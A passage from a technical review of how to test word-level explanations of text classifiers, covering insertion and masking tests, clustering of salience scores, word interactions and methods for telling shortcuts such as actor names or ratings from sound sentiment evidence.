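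The developer can also remove the listed words from the training texts and train a new classifier, so that it is accustomed to the gaps. But the new classifier can learn to rely on a substitute, such as "host" for "posting", so its accuracy may hardly change even if the old classifier relied entirely on the removed word. The result would show whether the data contain a substitute for the word, rather than whether the existing classifier uses the word.

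A language model can replace a listed word with another that fits the sentence, which keeps the text readable, but the test result depends on the word it picks. In "a terrible film", replacing "terrible" with "awful" keeps the evidence for a negative review, while replacing it with "great" adds evidence for a positive one. The developer should therefore try several replacements, read some of them, and average the results.

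Mor and colleagues avoided gaps by writing short, natural sentences around listed words. They added one sentence at a time to every text with the opposite label and measured the drop in accuracy. They then repeated the test with the same sentences, but replaced the listed word with a more neutral one or removed it.

| Sentence added | Class the listed word supports | Drop with the listed word | Drop with the alternative |
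|---|---|---|---|
| It is just a **small** / usual item. | Genuine toy review | 60% | 8% |
| This store contained **classic** / board games. | Spam toy review | 52% | 0% |
| People should **support** / back others more. | Positive tweet | 62% | 1% |
| The pandemic affected **crude** / (no word) oil prices. | Negative tweet | 57% | 7% |

Over the eight sentences, the average drop was 52% with the listed word and 3.5% with the alternative. The rest of each added sentence is the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference. This is good evidence that the classifiers respond to these words. The main weakness is that the researchers wrote the sentences and chose one alternative for each by hand. Testing several randomly chosen alternatives for each sentence would make the result more convincing.

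The same idea works for deletion. If removing any word damages a text, the developer can also remove an unimportant word and subtract its effect from that of the listed word. The control has to do the same amount of damage, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) removes the same number of tokens for each explanation method it compares, and the same number on average when it removes random tokens. For a class vocabulary, the control words also need to be about as common as the listed words. Most words in a vocabulary are rare, and almost any list would look good compared with a random word that occurs in only two documents.

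### Tests on recent detectors and moderation services

These tests would be useful for detectors of AI-written text, because a false alarm can lead to an accusation of cheating. Yet *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes the field as lacking a causal explanation of how detection works.

In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), Morloher, Reschke and Mady made a class vocabulary for a detector based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They averaged SHAP scores over 50 AI-written news articles that the detector had identified correctly. The top words included "If", "interested" and "questions", along with "charity" and "Sally". They conclude that the detector reacts to the offers of help that chatbots often put at the end of a text, such as an invitation to get in touch.

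That is plausible, but the evidence consists of salience scores and a few individual articles. An insertion test would take little work, since Morloher and colleagues already have 1,199 human-written articles, only one of which the detector flagged. They could add "If you are interested, please get in touch" to one copy of each article and a sentence of the same length without the listed words to another, then compare the detector's scores. Replacing "Sally" with other names would show whether that name affects the score or merely occurred in one of the 50 articles.

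*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) tests formatting with a placebo edit, the kind of control that word tests need. In some collections of scientific abstracts, the human-written texts still have the line breaks of the original files, while the AI-written ones are single blocks, so a detector could tell them apart without using the wording. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave AI-written abstracts the line breaks, spacing and punctuation style typical of human-written ones, and used a program to check that every letter and digit stayed the same. As a placebo, they made the same kind of edit using formatting typical of AI-written texts.

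They tested three public detectors, none of which had trained on these collections. On the three sets of abstracts with this artefact, the human formatting lowered the average AI score of one detector, a RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT answers, by 0.20 to 0.27 more than the placebo did. It also reversed 42% to 58% more of that detector's correct decisions. (The paper's abstract gives 20–27% for the reversals, but that range matches the fall in the score.) The average score of another detector, RADAR, hardly changed. In another collection, the AI-written texts were the ones with line breaks, and the RoBERTa detector's score moved the other way, by 0.17, which a general sensitivity to edited text could not explain.

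Voznyuk and Grabovoy prefer the average change in score to the share of reversed decisions. The share is calculated only from texts that the detector had classified correctly, which may be the ones with the most typical AI formatting. A masking test that used only correctly classified texts would have the same bias.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) studies hate speech detection by five commercial moderation services as they were in 2024, comparing word lists with a separate test of identity terms. The lists rank words by their average SHAP score over the texts each service got wrong. For OpenAI's service, the top words behind false alarms in one dataset were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". The separate test used about 35,000 pairs of sentences that were identical except that terms for marginalised groups in one were replaced with terms for dominant groups in the other.

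The swap test results partly match the word lists. Terms for LGBTQ people appeared on several of the lists, and they raised the hate score relative to their replacements in every service. But OpenAI's service seemed the least biased of the five in the swap test, despite the identity terms on its list. Both findings can be true, because a swap measures only the difference between two words. If "muslim" and "christian" both raise the score by 0.20, swapping them doesn't change it. Inserting each word into a neutral sentence would show the increase.

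The error rates of Google's service had led the researchers to expect it to react strongly to terms for Muslims, but it did not do so in the swap test. They suggest that other words in the same texts, such as "Islam", may have caused the errors. A list of salient words would not have shown which words were responsible, because salience can be spread across words that often occur together.

Swaps also changed the score more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, where other words had already pushed it close to its maximum. A developer should therefore insert words into texts that score well below the maximum.

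### A sound test

A convincing test of a class vocabulary doesn't need any new methods. It combines precautions that the studies above mostly took one at a time:

1. Make the list from one set of documents and test it on another, preferably including texts from a different source. *Ben-Misandry* (2026), which presents a classifier for Bengali hate comments, shows why the source matters. SHAP and LIME picked out the same top words, but the paper warns that these may partly reflect the habits of GPT-4.1, which generated the comments, and that only real comments could settle the question.
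2. For each listed word, choose perhaps 20 random control words that occur in about as many documents. Insert them at the same positions in the same texts, and mask them in texts of the same class.
3. Test a PMI list of the same length, with the same minimum frequency threshold. Compare the words that are on only one of the lists.
4. Report the result for each word, with the number of texts behind it.

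The number of texts matters most for masking, because the developer can insert a word into as many texts as necessary but can mask it only where it occurs. If the change in probability has a standard deviation of 0.25 across texts, inserting a word into 1,000 texts gives an average change with a standard error of 0.008. Masking a word that occurs in only 15 texts gives a standard error of 0.065.

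Here are invented results for four words from a "negative" list, using 1,000 positive reviews for insertion. Inserting the control words raised the probability by 0.02 on average, and masking them lowered it by 0.01.

| Word | Rise on insertion | Fall on masking | Negative reviews containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0.42 | 0.31 | 180 |
| avoid | 0.25 | 0.03 | 15 |
| sequel | 0.11 | 0.09 | 64 |
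| plot | 0.03 | 0.01 | 300 |

The classifier clearly responds to "terrible". It also responds to "sequel", though less strongly, so the developer's suspicion about sequels was right. "Plot" has no more effect than a random word and should be removed from the list. Inserting "avoid" has a large effect, but masking it has almost none. Fifteen reviews may be too few to detect the effect, or reviews that contain "avoid" may usually contain "terrible" as well. Masking both words together would help distinguish these explanations. Reporting only the average rise for the four words, 0.20, would make the whole list look successful, including "plot".

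## What a list of single words hides

A class vocabulary averages over every text in a class, so it mostly describes the common cases. A pattern can decide the label in one text out of twenty yet hardly affect the ranking. Ebert and colleagues found one such pattern, the ratings in IMDB film reviews, by sorting the reviews into groups and averaging within each.

### Sorting the reviews before averaging

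The method is called clustering, and it puts reviews with similar salience scores together. Ebert and colleagues applied it to 2,500 reviews that BERT had labelled negative:

1. Keep each review's top five scores and scale them to unit length, as for the toxic vocabulary. Each review becomes a row of numbers with one place for every token in BERT's vocabulary, nearly all of them zero.
2. Choose the number of groups, here five, and pick a starting centre for each.
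3. Assign every review to the nearest centre, then move each centre to the average of its reviews. Repeat until the groups stop changing. (This procedure is k-means.)
4. Rank the tokens in each centre. A centre is the average of its reviews' scores, so the ranking is a class vocabulary for that group alone, using the document mean.

After scaling, the squared distance between two reviews is 2 minus twice the sum of the products of their scores for each token they share. Suppose one review has scores of 0.8 for "10" and 0.6 for "4", and another has 0.8 for "10" and 0.6 for "3". They share only "10", so the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.64 = 0.72. A review whose salient tokens are "dull" and "long" shares none with either, so its squared distance from both is 2, the maximum for unsigned scores.

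These were the five groups:

| Share of the sample | Top five tokens |
|---|---|
| 71% | terrible, horrible, boring, recommend, dull |
| 8% | worst, terrible, avoid, bad, horrible |
| 8% | bad, horrible, acting, worst, recommend |
| 6% | awful, worst, avoid, bad, terrible |
| 5% | 10, 4, 3, /, 2 |

Four of the groups are of little use to a developer, since their lists overlap heavily and contain the words anyone would expect. The smallest group stands out. In a single list for all 2,500 reviews, though, a token that scored 0.45 in every review in this group and zero elsewhere would have a document mean of about 0.02, while a word with the same score in one review out of five would have a mean of 0.09. Even if "10" made the list, it would appear among words like "awful", and a reader might not guess that it came from ratings.

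To pick out the 245 rated reviews in the sample, Ebert and colleagues searched for expressions such as "3 out of 10". This let them compare salience scores with other ways of describing a review. For each description, they reported the group with the highest share of rated reviews:

| Description of each review | Size of the group | Share of the group with ratings (precision) | Share of rated reviews in the group (recall) |
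|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 scores | 5% | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients scores | 12% | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| PMI values | 16% | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| BERT's own summary of the text | 47% | 0.12 | 0.58 |

Ratings occur in about 10% of the whole sample, so a random group would have a precision of about 0.10. The group from Integrated Gradients had barely higher precision. Yet on film reviews with a planted two-token rule, the same method's best group had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.85.

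The result for gradient L2 doesn't depend much on the number of groups. With 20 groups instead of five, precision was still 0.98 and recall was 0.47. Ebert and colleagues also tried a version that uses the tokens' embeddings, so that "3" and "4" count as similar. Recall rose only to 0.53, which suggests differences between the digits were not the main reason for the missing reviews.

They repeated the analysis on reviews that BERT had labelled positive and found the same pattern with ratings from 7 to 10. Other researchers had already noticed the ratings by reading reviews, so this tested the method on a known pattern. A pattern with less conspicuous tokens might form an equally clean group that nobody recognises.

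The idea came from work on images. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) clustered maps of the pixels that mattered to a classifier. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Their method links each map to its nearest neighbours and uses the resulting network to suggest how many groups there are, a number that k-means users have to choose themselves. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) justifies clustering on the grounds that single maps can't show that a model consistently avoids spurious cues.

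### Words that matter only together

A second weakness of word lists is that they don't show how words combine. With the planted two-token rule, a class vocabulary for "negative" might list both made-up tokens, but it would not show that each counts only when the other is present.

The usual insertion test would make matters worse. Inserting either token alone should have almost no effect, so a developer would conclude that both were false alarms and remove them. The remedy is to insert each token alone and then both together, and to compute:

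interaction = p(both) − p(first only) − p(second only) + p(neither)

Here p is the average probability of the class. These are invented results for two pairs of words inserted into positive reviews:

| Pair | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that count only together | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Words that are each enough alone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.75 |

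A large positive value means that the words work as a combination, and a large negative value means that one can replace the other.

Testing every pair is impractical, because 30,000 tokens form about 450 million pairs. But a text's five highest-scoring tokens form only ten pairs, so 2,500 reviews yield at most 25,000. Counting how often each of these pairs occurs takes seconds and would probably have turned up "10" with "/". Two words can occur together often without acting as a combination, so the developer still has to run the insertion test on the most frequent pairs.

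Ebert and colleagues found a real pair in the Wikipedia comments. They plotted 10,000 comments using t-SNE, which places texts with similar scores close together. One dense patch consisted of harmless comments that all began "redirect talk:" followed by a page title. Software had generated these comments, which made up almost 1% of the training data and over 1% of the test data. BERT apparently treated the phrase as strong evidence that a comment was harmless. PMI didn't link either word on its own to the harmless class.

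The classifier's accuracy would not have revealed this problem either. BERT classified 93% of the test comments correctly. If 1% of the comments were of this kind and BERT classified them all correctly, its accuracy on the rest would be 92.9%. These comments are still a waste of training data, since they contain nothing that helps distinguish polite from abusive language.

A word's effect can also depend on the words around it. Ebert and colleagues separately mapped the 487 test comments containing "gay". Some patches of the map held harmless comments in which "homosexual", "sexuality" or "LGBT" was also among the five most salient tokens. BERT had evidently learned that neutral discussions of sexual orientation are usually harmless, although it gave a high toxicity score to a sentence objecting to disrespect towards gay people. A single average for "gay" would combine both kinds of comment.

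To repair the classifier, Ebert and colleagues recommend adding harmless training comments that contain "gay" in contexts other than sexual orientation. More harmless comments about sexual orientation would add little to what BERT has already learned.

With an unsigned method such as gradient L2, the patches could separate only because the other salient tokens differed. Clustering on these scores would miss a reversal in a word's effect if the other salient tokens stayed the same.

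### Starting from one puzzling error

Clustering works best for patterns that cover at least a few per cent of the texts. For rarer patterns, a developer can start with a single strange prediction and look for training texts with similar scores. This nearest-neighbour search uses the same rows of numbers and the same distance measure as the clustering.

Ebert and colleagues used this method on the 28 puzzling errors mentioned earlier, retrieving for each one the five closest training comments whose label matched BERT's wrong prediction. One error was a harmless comment about dogs that contained "pee". Its closest neighbours included a threat to urinate on someone, which suggests that BERT had learned to treat the word as abusive. The fragment "ck", which came from broken-up swear words, shows the method's value better because it would make no sense by itself on a list of toxic words.

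| Description used for the search | Errors with a plausible explanation, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Gradient L2 scores | 22 |
| PMI values | 20 |
| Average of the token embeddings | 9 |
| BERT's own summary of the text | 6 |

Ebert and colleagues caution that the small gap between salience and PMI may not be significant. Their lead over the embedding-based searches is much more convincing. Salience and PMI both match comments by particular tokens, which may be why their results are easier to interpret.

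The search is biased, though, because it retrieves only training comments with the label that BERT wrongly predicted. For a harmless comment that BERT labelled toxic, every neighbour is toxic, so almost any shared word will seem to have caused the error. Even if the training data contained 50 harmless comments with "pee" for every toxic one, the search would retrieve only the toxic ones. A developer should retrieve neighbours with both labels, then remove the suspected word from the original comment and check whether the prediction changes.

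### What no word list can represent

Some things that influence a classifier are not words at all. Ebert and colleagues point out that their rows of scores ignore word order, so neither their clusters nor their neighbours can reveal patterns that depend on it. The same goes for the length of a text, the position of a word, and cases where only one part of the input matters. A class vocabulary has all of these limits. The examples in this table are invented:

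| What affects the label | Example | An edit that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | "Not good, actually bad" and "not bad, actually good" contain the same words | Swap "good" and "bad" |
| Negation | "Not" reverses the word after it but has no effect on the next sentence | Move "not" to another sentence |
| Position | "Avoid" counts only in the last sentence | Move that sentence to the start |
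| Length | Reviews of under 20 words tend to get the negative label | Add neutral sentences |
| Combination | "Funny" counts against a film only after "tries to be" | Insert each part alone, then both |
| Overlap between two texts | A sentence that repeats another's words gets the label "follows from it" | Paraphrase one sentence |

In practice, a list of single words most often hides how the classifier handles negation. "Not" topped the list for genuine toy reviews, but the list can't show whether the classifier interprets the word correctly. The developer can check by inserting "not" where it doesn't reverse an opinion, as in "not only".

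Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, replace the word list with a list of small programs. Each program gives a yes-or-no answer about a text, so it can check for a word, a length or the overlap between two sentences. The procedure has four main steps:

1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns, each with a program that detects it.
2. The programs run on 5,000 training examples. A pattern survives if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
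3. The classifier labels examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If it still chooses the associated label unusually often, the pattern goes forward.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the meaning that determines the label. If the probability of the associated label falls reliably, the classifier depends on the pattern.

They tested BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs labelled as contradiction, entailment or neutral. The procedure rediscovered two known weaknesses, which were reliance on overlapping words and on negation. It confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Word counts from the training data could not have shown this difference, because both models were trained on the same data.

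The main weakness is that a language model has to propose the pattern first. In sentiment experiments on SST2 and IMDB, Ravuru and Srivastava found no pattern that the classifier exploited, and they regard this as the correct result. This finding is hard to reconcile with the IMDB ratings. One possible explanation is that "contains a rating" doesn't predict the label, since good and bad reviews both have ratings. Only a more specific program, such as "contains a rating below 5 out of 10", would have passed the second step. Clustering salience scores doesn't require anyone to guess the pattern, so the two methods complement each other.

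### What else an average leaves out

A developer who keeps a single list can still make it more informative by reporting more than the average. Okeson and colleagues studied this with models that make predictions from tables of data about people. They ranked each model's features by four statistics of their SHAP scores:

- The mean absolute score, which is the standard choice.
- The range, which is the highest score minus the lowest.
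- The typical range, which is the 95th percentile minus the 5th, so that a few extreme cases have no effect.
- The share of people for whom the feature is among the three most important.

For a model that predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, the ranking of features depended on how the scores were summarized. Capital gains had a higher mean absolute score than weekly working hours (0.73 compared with 0.43), but were among the top three features for fewer people (20% compared with 34%). Capital losses ranked eighth by the mean but second by the range, because a few people had unusually large losses.

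Okeson and colleagues also interviewed developers who used such rankings. All ten people in the first round relied on the mean absolute score somewhere in their work, even though some knew its faults. Seven returned for a second round. They first explained a model using the standard ranking, and most based their descriptions on a few top features. After seeing all four rankings, they reconsidered their answers and became less certain, and one no longer knew which ranking to trust.

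The researchers had hoped for this loss of confidence, and it had practical benefits. Five of the seven participants said they would investigate features that ranked differently on different lists. One noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible and probably came from missing or mistyped values. Participants complained mainly about the extra time. The study can't establish how common these reactions are, because it had only seven participants, all experienced and all shown the standard ranking first. But it suggests that a single ranking makes people overconfident, and a short list of words could easily have the same effect.

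The four statistics need adjusting for text because most words are absent from most documents. If a word occurs in fewer than 5% of the documents and its scores are positive, its 5th and 95th percentiles are both zero. The typical range would therefore be zero for almost the whole vocabulary. Computing it only over the documents that contain the word avoids this.

In a hypothetical class of 1,000 negative reviews, "dull" occurs in 200 and always has a salience score of 0.30. The word "10" occurs in 100 reviews. It scores 0.80 in the 40 where it is part of a rating, and 0.02 in the other 60, where it appears in phrases such as "10 minutes".

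| Word | Document mean | Occurrence mean | Typical range, all reviews | Typical range, reviews with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.060 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

The two words have similar occurrence means, but the last column shows that "10" matters a lot in some reviews and hardly at all in others. The developer can then read a few reviews of each kind. The same column would also help identify a word whose positive and negative scores cancel out in the average.

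### Between one list and single texts

Several recent methods explain a model with a handful of descriptions, each covering part of the data. Three are worth knowing about, although none of the papers tests its method on ordinary text.

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts from explanations that can also make predictions, such as LIME's linear models. An explanation made for one example often predicts the model's output for many others, so most of a large collection is redundant. The method picks the explanation that accounts for the most examples, then repeatedly adds the one that accounts for the most remaining examples. This procedure is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many examples as the best possible set of the same size. On many of the twelve datasets tested, five explanations predicted the model's output about as well as the full set of 500.

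The dataset closest to text describes each email by 57 measurements and labels it as spam or not. Ordinary text would be harder because LIME's explanation of a review assigns weights only to the words in that review, so it reveals little about a review with different words. Five such explanations would cover very little of a 30,000-token vocabulary.

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the examples into groups and recomputes the scores within each one, because methods such as SHAP and LIME compare an example with others that may lie outside its group. It alternates between recomputing the scores and redrawing the groups until the result stops improving. In a made-up medical dataset, the ordinary scores showed age mattering more than family history for almost every patient. Recomputing the scores within groups revealed one group in which family history mattered more.

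However, the groups varied between runs. On a scale where 100% means identical groups and about 0% means chance agreement, repeated runs scored between 33% and 44% on the three datasets (patients, bicycle rentals and handwritten digits). A simpler method that splits the data with a decision tree scored 47% on the patients and 100% on the other two. Recomputing would also make no difference to gradient L2, which scores each text independently.

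Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, question whether ordinary salience scores are a good basis for groups. They built a model that adds features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. Shapley values can credit feature 3 even when the model isn't using it, because they average over cases where feature 6 has the other sign. Of the two features in use, Shapley values identified 41% on average and LIME 53%.

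For each feature, Amoukou and Brunel instead train a second model without it and measure how much worse that model predicts each example. They then group the examples by these results and average within each group. This method identified 97% of the features in use. On real data about diabetes, grouping examples by their SHAP values worked no better than using the SHAP values directly. Clustering salience scores may therefore not help, though Ebert and colleagues' digit group shows that it can work when the scores are good enough.

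Their method would be very slow for a class vocabulary, since each token would need its own retrained classifier. At the 12 minutes per classifier that Bogaert and colleagues needed, 30,000 tokens would take about 250 days on one graphics processor. They also give an example where unsigned scores fail. If a model outputs feature 2 when feature 1 is positive, and minus feature 2 when feature 1 is negative, the unsigned scores are the same in both cases, so no clustering method can separate them. Adding signed scores solves the problem.

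Subgroup lists have been more practical for text when the groups are not derived from the scores. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* does this for a detector of chatbots posing as customers. It divides each message by what the customer is doing, such as stating the number of travellers or the preferred area for a hotel. For each purpose, it averages the salience scores into two lists, one for AI-written messages and one for human-written messages. To explain a new message, it combines the lists for the purposes found in that message. These lists did better than a single list for the whole class.

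The method depends on another model to identify the purposes, and that model's mistakes will put words on the wrong lists. Many useful divisions don't need a model. A developer can split the texts by length, by source or by whether they contain a digit, and average the existing scores again with very little extra computation. Splitting the negative film reviews by whether they contain a digit would probably have brought the ratings to the top of one list.

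## Telling shortcuts from sound evidence

"Terrible" and "Spielberg" can both rank high in a class vocabulary for film reviews, and both can pass an insertion test. A high rank shows that the classifier relies on a word, but not whether it should. Wang and colleagues give the example of a review that calls Spielberg a great storyteller but says this film didn't work. A classifier that has learned to treat his name as praise labels the review positive.

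A classifier can learn such a habit from few examples. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every test review whose opinion contradicted the name. Even when they planted each name in only 0.1% of the reviews, or about 25, and gave a fifth of those the opposite label, accuracy on the contradicting reviews fell by 4 percentage points.

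As a rough test, a word is sound evidence if changing it would change the correct label. Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" can turn a negative review into a positive one, but replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name doesn't change the opinion. A person can judge twenty words this way in a few minutes, but not several thousand. Wang and colleagues tried to automate this by ranking words by attention score, penalizing rare words, and then applying two filters.

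### Comparing two datasets

The first filter assumes that sound evidence works wherever the task is the same. "Terrible" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" only in reviews of films. The developer runs one classifier on two datasets, ranks the words for each, and rescales the importances to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled importance = (importance − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

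Subtracting the second dataset's figure from the first gives a difference for each word, and the words with the largest differences are the suspects.

Suppose a classifier trained on film reviews produces importances for the negative class that range from −12 to −2 for films and from −11 to −3 for restaurants. The values are negative because they are logarithms of numbers between 0 and 1.

| Word | Films | Rescaled | Restaurants | Rescaled | Difference |
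|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | −2.5 | 0.95 | −3.4 | 0.95 | 0 |
| unwatchable | −3.0 | 0.90 | −9.0 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| sequel | −4.0 | 0.80 | −9.4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The filter correctly clears "terrible" and flags "sequel". But it also flags "unwatchable", which is a sound reason to call a film bad but is unlikely to appear in a restaurant review. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving "delicious" as an example from restaurant reviews. The frequency penalty probably makes the problem worse, because a word that is rare in the second dataset loses importance there whatever its scores.

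The filter misses a shortcut that works in both datasets. If reviewers on two film sites both write ratings such as "3/10", the digits will matter on both and the difference in salience will be small. Ravuru and Srivastava object that the method needs a dataset without the shortcut, which is rarely available when people collected and labelled both datasets in the same way.

Comparing whole sets of scores has also failed to predict which classifiers will do badly on new data. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) averaged each token's Integrated Gradients scores on film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets, then compared the averages for each pair of datasets. Three versions of this measure had correlations of 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04 with the drop in F1 score when a classifier moved from one dataset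 to the other. With only 12 pairs, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. Their explanation, which is still relevant to word lists, is that the tokens two datasets share are mostly general sentiment words with stable scores, while many of the troublesome tokens occur in only one dataset.

### Replacing suspects with synonyms

The second filter is meant to keep words like "delicious" from being mistaken for shortcuts. If a word is sound evidence, its synonyms should be too, so replacing it with one should make little difference, whereas a shortcut may depend on one particular word. Wang and colleagues take synonyms from word vectors adapted for finding them, from the dictionary database WordNet and from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They replace the suspected word in every text that contains it and measure the change in accuracy.

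In the invented example, 200 film reviews contain "sequel", and the classifier labels 180 of them correctly (90%). Replacing the word with "follow-up" and then with "continuation" produces 400 edited reviews, of which the classifier labels 312 correctly (78%), a fall of 12 percentage points. Replacing "unwatchable" with "unbearable" and "dreadful" lowers accuracy from 92% to 90%. With a threshold of 5 points, only "sequel" remains a suspected shortcut.

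In practice, replacing a word with a synonym can also change the text's grammar or meaning. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, changing "bread" to "loaf" in a complaint about stale bread flipped the label from negative to positive. But the edited review contained the phrase "keep loaf I made fresh", and the broken grammar may have caused the flip. In another example, they changed "iPhone" to "ipod", which is a different product.

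The filter can also let a real shortcut through as sound evidence, because neural networks give similar words similar embeddings, so a classifier's reliance on a word can extend to its synonyms. In *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024) describe a BERT classifier that correctly labelled an Amazon review negative, apparently because of words such as "back", "anything" and "through". The label stayed the same when they replaced ten highlighted words with WordNet synonyms. Yet adding "back", "through" and "anything" to a positive review made the classifier label it negative.

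Measuring accuracy can also miss a word's effect. Suppose replacing "sequel" causes the classifier to mislabel ten bad reviews it used to get right and correctly label ten good reviews it used to get wrong. Twenty labels have changed, but accuracy is the same. The average change in the probability of "negative" would show the effect.

### What the annotators confirmed

Wang and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on SST-2, which has 67,349 training sentences from film reviews, and compared its important words on SST-2 and on Yelp reviews. They trained another on 80,000 Amazon reviews of kitchen products and compared kitchen with electronics reviews. Three crowd workers then looked at each suspect in sample sentences and answered whether it determined the sentiment. If not, it counted as a shortcut. These are the shares of the top 50 words that counted:

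| Dataset | Ranking alone | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing datasets hardly helped with the film reviews, where most of the improvement came from the synonyms. For kitchen products, the unfiltered ranking already consisted mostly of words like "utensils" and the brand name "Cuisinart".

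These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the workers judged the words and not the classifier. Most English words don't determine sentiment, so a random list would also have high precision. Wang and colleagues partly address this by reporting the average rescaled importance of the confirmed words, which stayed high but fell from 0.96 to 0.85 on SST-2. Some of the gain in precision may come from moving down the ranking, where sentiment words are less common. A fair comparison would use unfiltered words of the same importance.

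The workers agreed fairly well with one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement), but some of their verdicts are doubtful. For example, the confirmed shortcuts for film reviews include "recycled" and "sitcom", but a critic who calls a plot recycled is usually complaining, so the word is reasonable evidence of a negative review.

A test on biographies avoids this difficulty because the shortcuts were known in advance. The classifier had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians, using data that deliberately included few female surgeons and few male physicians. Six of the method's top ten words were gendered, such as "she" and "mrs.", and its top 50 included nine of the 12 gendered words listed in earlier research.

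### Words that change their neighbours

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs only one dataset. The method gives each token to the model by itself, before and after fine-tuning, and finds its neighbours, the 100 tokens with the most similar internal representations. Before RoBERTa was fine-tuned on SST-2, the neighbours of "spielberg" included "rosenberg" and "goldberg". Afterwards, they included "exquisite" and "remarkable", because the model had started to represent the name as a word of praise.

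To put a number on this, they pair the old neighbours with the new ones and ask a reference classifier for the probability p of one class for each:

spurious score = average of |p(old neighbour) − p(new neighbour)|

One test of the score used Amazon reviews, filtered so that every remaining review containing "movie" was negative. For a classifier trained on these reviews, "movie" scored 67.4 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for "film", which the filtering did not target. For a classifier trained on an unfiltered sample, "movie" scored 0.09.

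The reference classifier in this test was trained on the unfiltered data. A developer with a real dataset has no such clean classifier, so in that case Chew and colleagues use the suspect classifier as its own reference. Its errors can then distort the scores. The score can also be high for words that are sound evidence. If the neighbours of "delicious" change from neutral food words to general praise, the score rises even though nothing has gone wrong.

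Annotators confirmed 53% of the top 50 words for SST-2 as shortcuts, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method. But Chew and colleagues asked them whether a word was "causally related to the labels", not whether a classifier should use it. Their examples were "amazing" for a related word and "computer" for an unrelated one. Judging a word without its context is a poor way to decide whether a classifier should use it. The confirmed shortcuts include "not", for example, although it can reverse an opinion.

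### Language models as judges

When Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure edits a suspected pattern out of a text, a second language model checks that the correct label still applies. The procedure handled sentiment words sensibly. On IMDB, the patterns included word lists such as "stupid", "crap" and "terrible", but removing the patterns changed BERT's probabilities by only 0.7 percentage points on average. BERT may still rely on "terrible", since other words in the edited reviews could express the same opinion.

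The same procedure failed to separate shortcuts from sound evidence in comments labelled for toxicity. It flagged mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation, which are plausible shortcuts, but also insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are sound evidence of toxicity. Removing the insults had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. However, a comment may no longer be toxic without its insult. A human reviewer found that 49 of 50 edited comments kept their correct label, but checked only five edits per pattern.

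Nguyen Tung and colleagues use word embeddings to check automatically whether the most important words are related in meaning to the class name. Measured against human judgements of about 8,000 predictions, their program was 142% more accurate than a rule based on the classifier's confidence. That rule is easy to beat because a classifier can be very confident for bad reasons. A word can also be related to the class name without being sound evidence. For example, "never" is related to "contradiction", but relying on it is a well-known shortcut in classifying sentence pairs.

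Researchers have also judged features inside the network instead of words. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), people judged 55 features in a biography classifier to be irrelevant to its task. Switching them off removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model to judge features, but *SAEBench* (2025) chose them without a language model to avoid the cost and possible bias.

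A language model may be more useful for suggesting why a word is on the list. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, started with a logistic regression classifier that treated "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review of a Chicago hotel. Language models suggested that fake reviews tend to use prominent place and brand names. Qu and colleagues turned this and eight other suggestions into features and tested them on hotels in three other cities. Adding them to the word features raised accuracy from 74% to 78%, and the names of those cities were also strong signs of fake reviews.

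Comparing datasets would probably have flagged "Chicago" as a shortcut, since the word is useless for hotels in Houston. The habit of naming the city in fake reviews does carry over to other cities. But crowd workers wrote the fake reviews in both datasets, so the habit may be less common among real fraudsters than among people paid to invent reviews for research. If so, naming the city is a shortcut that both datasets share.

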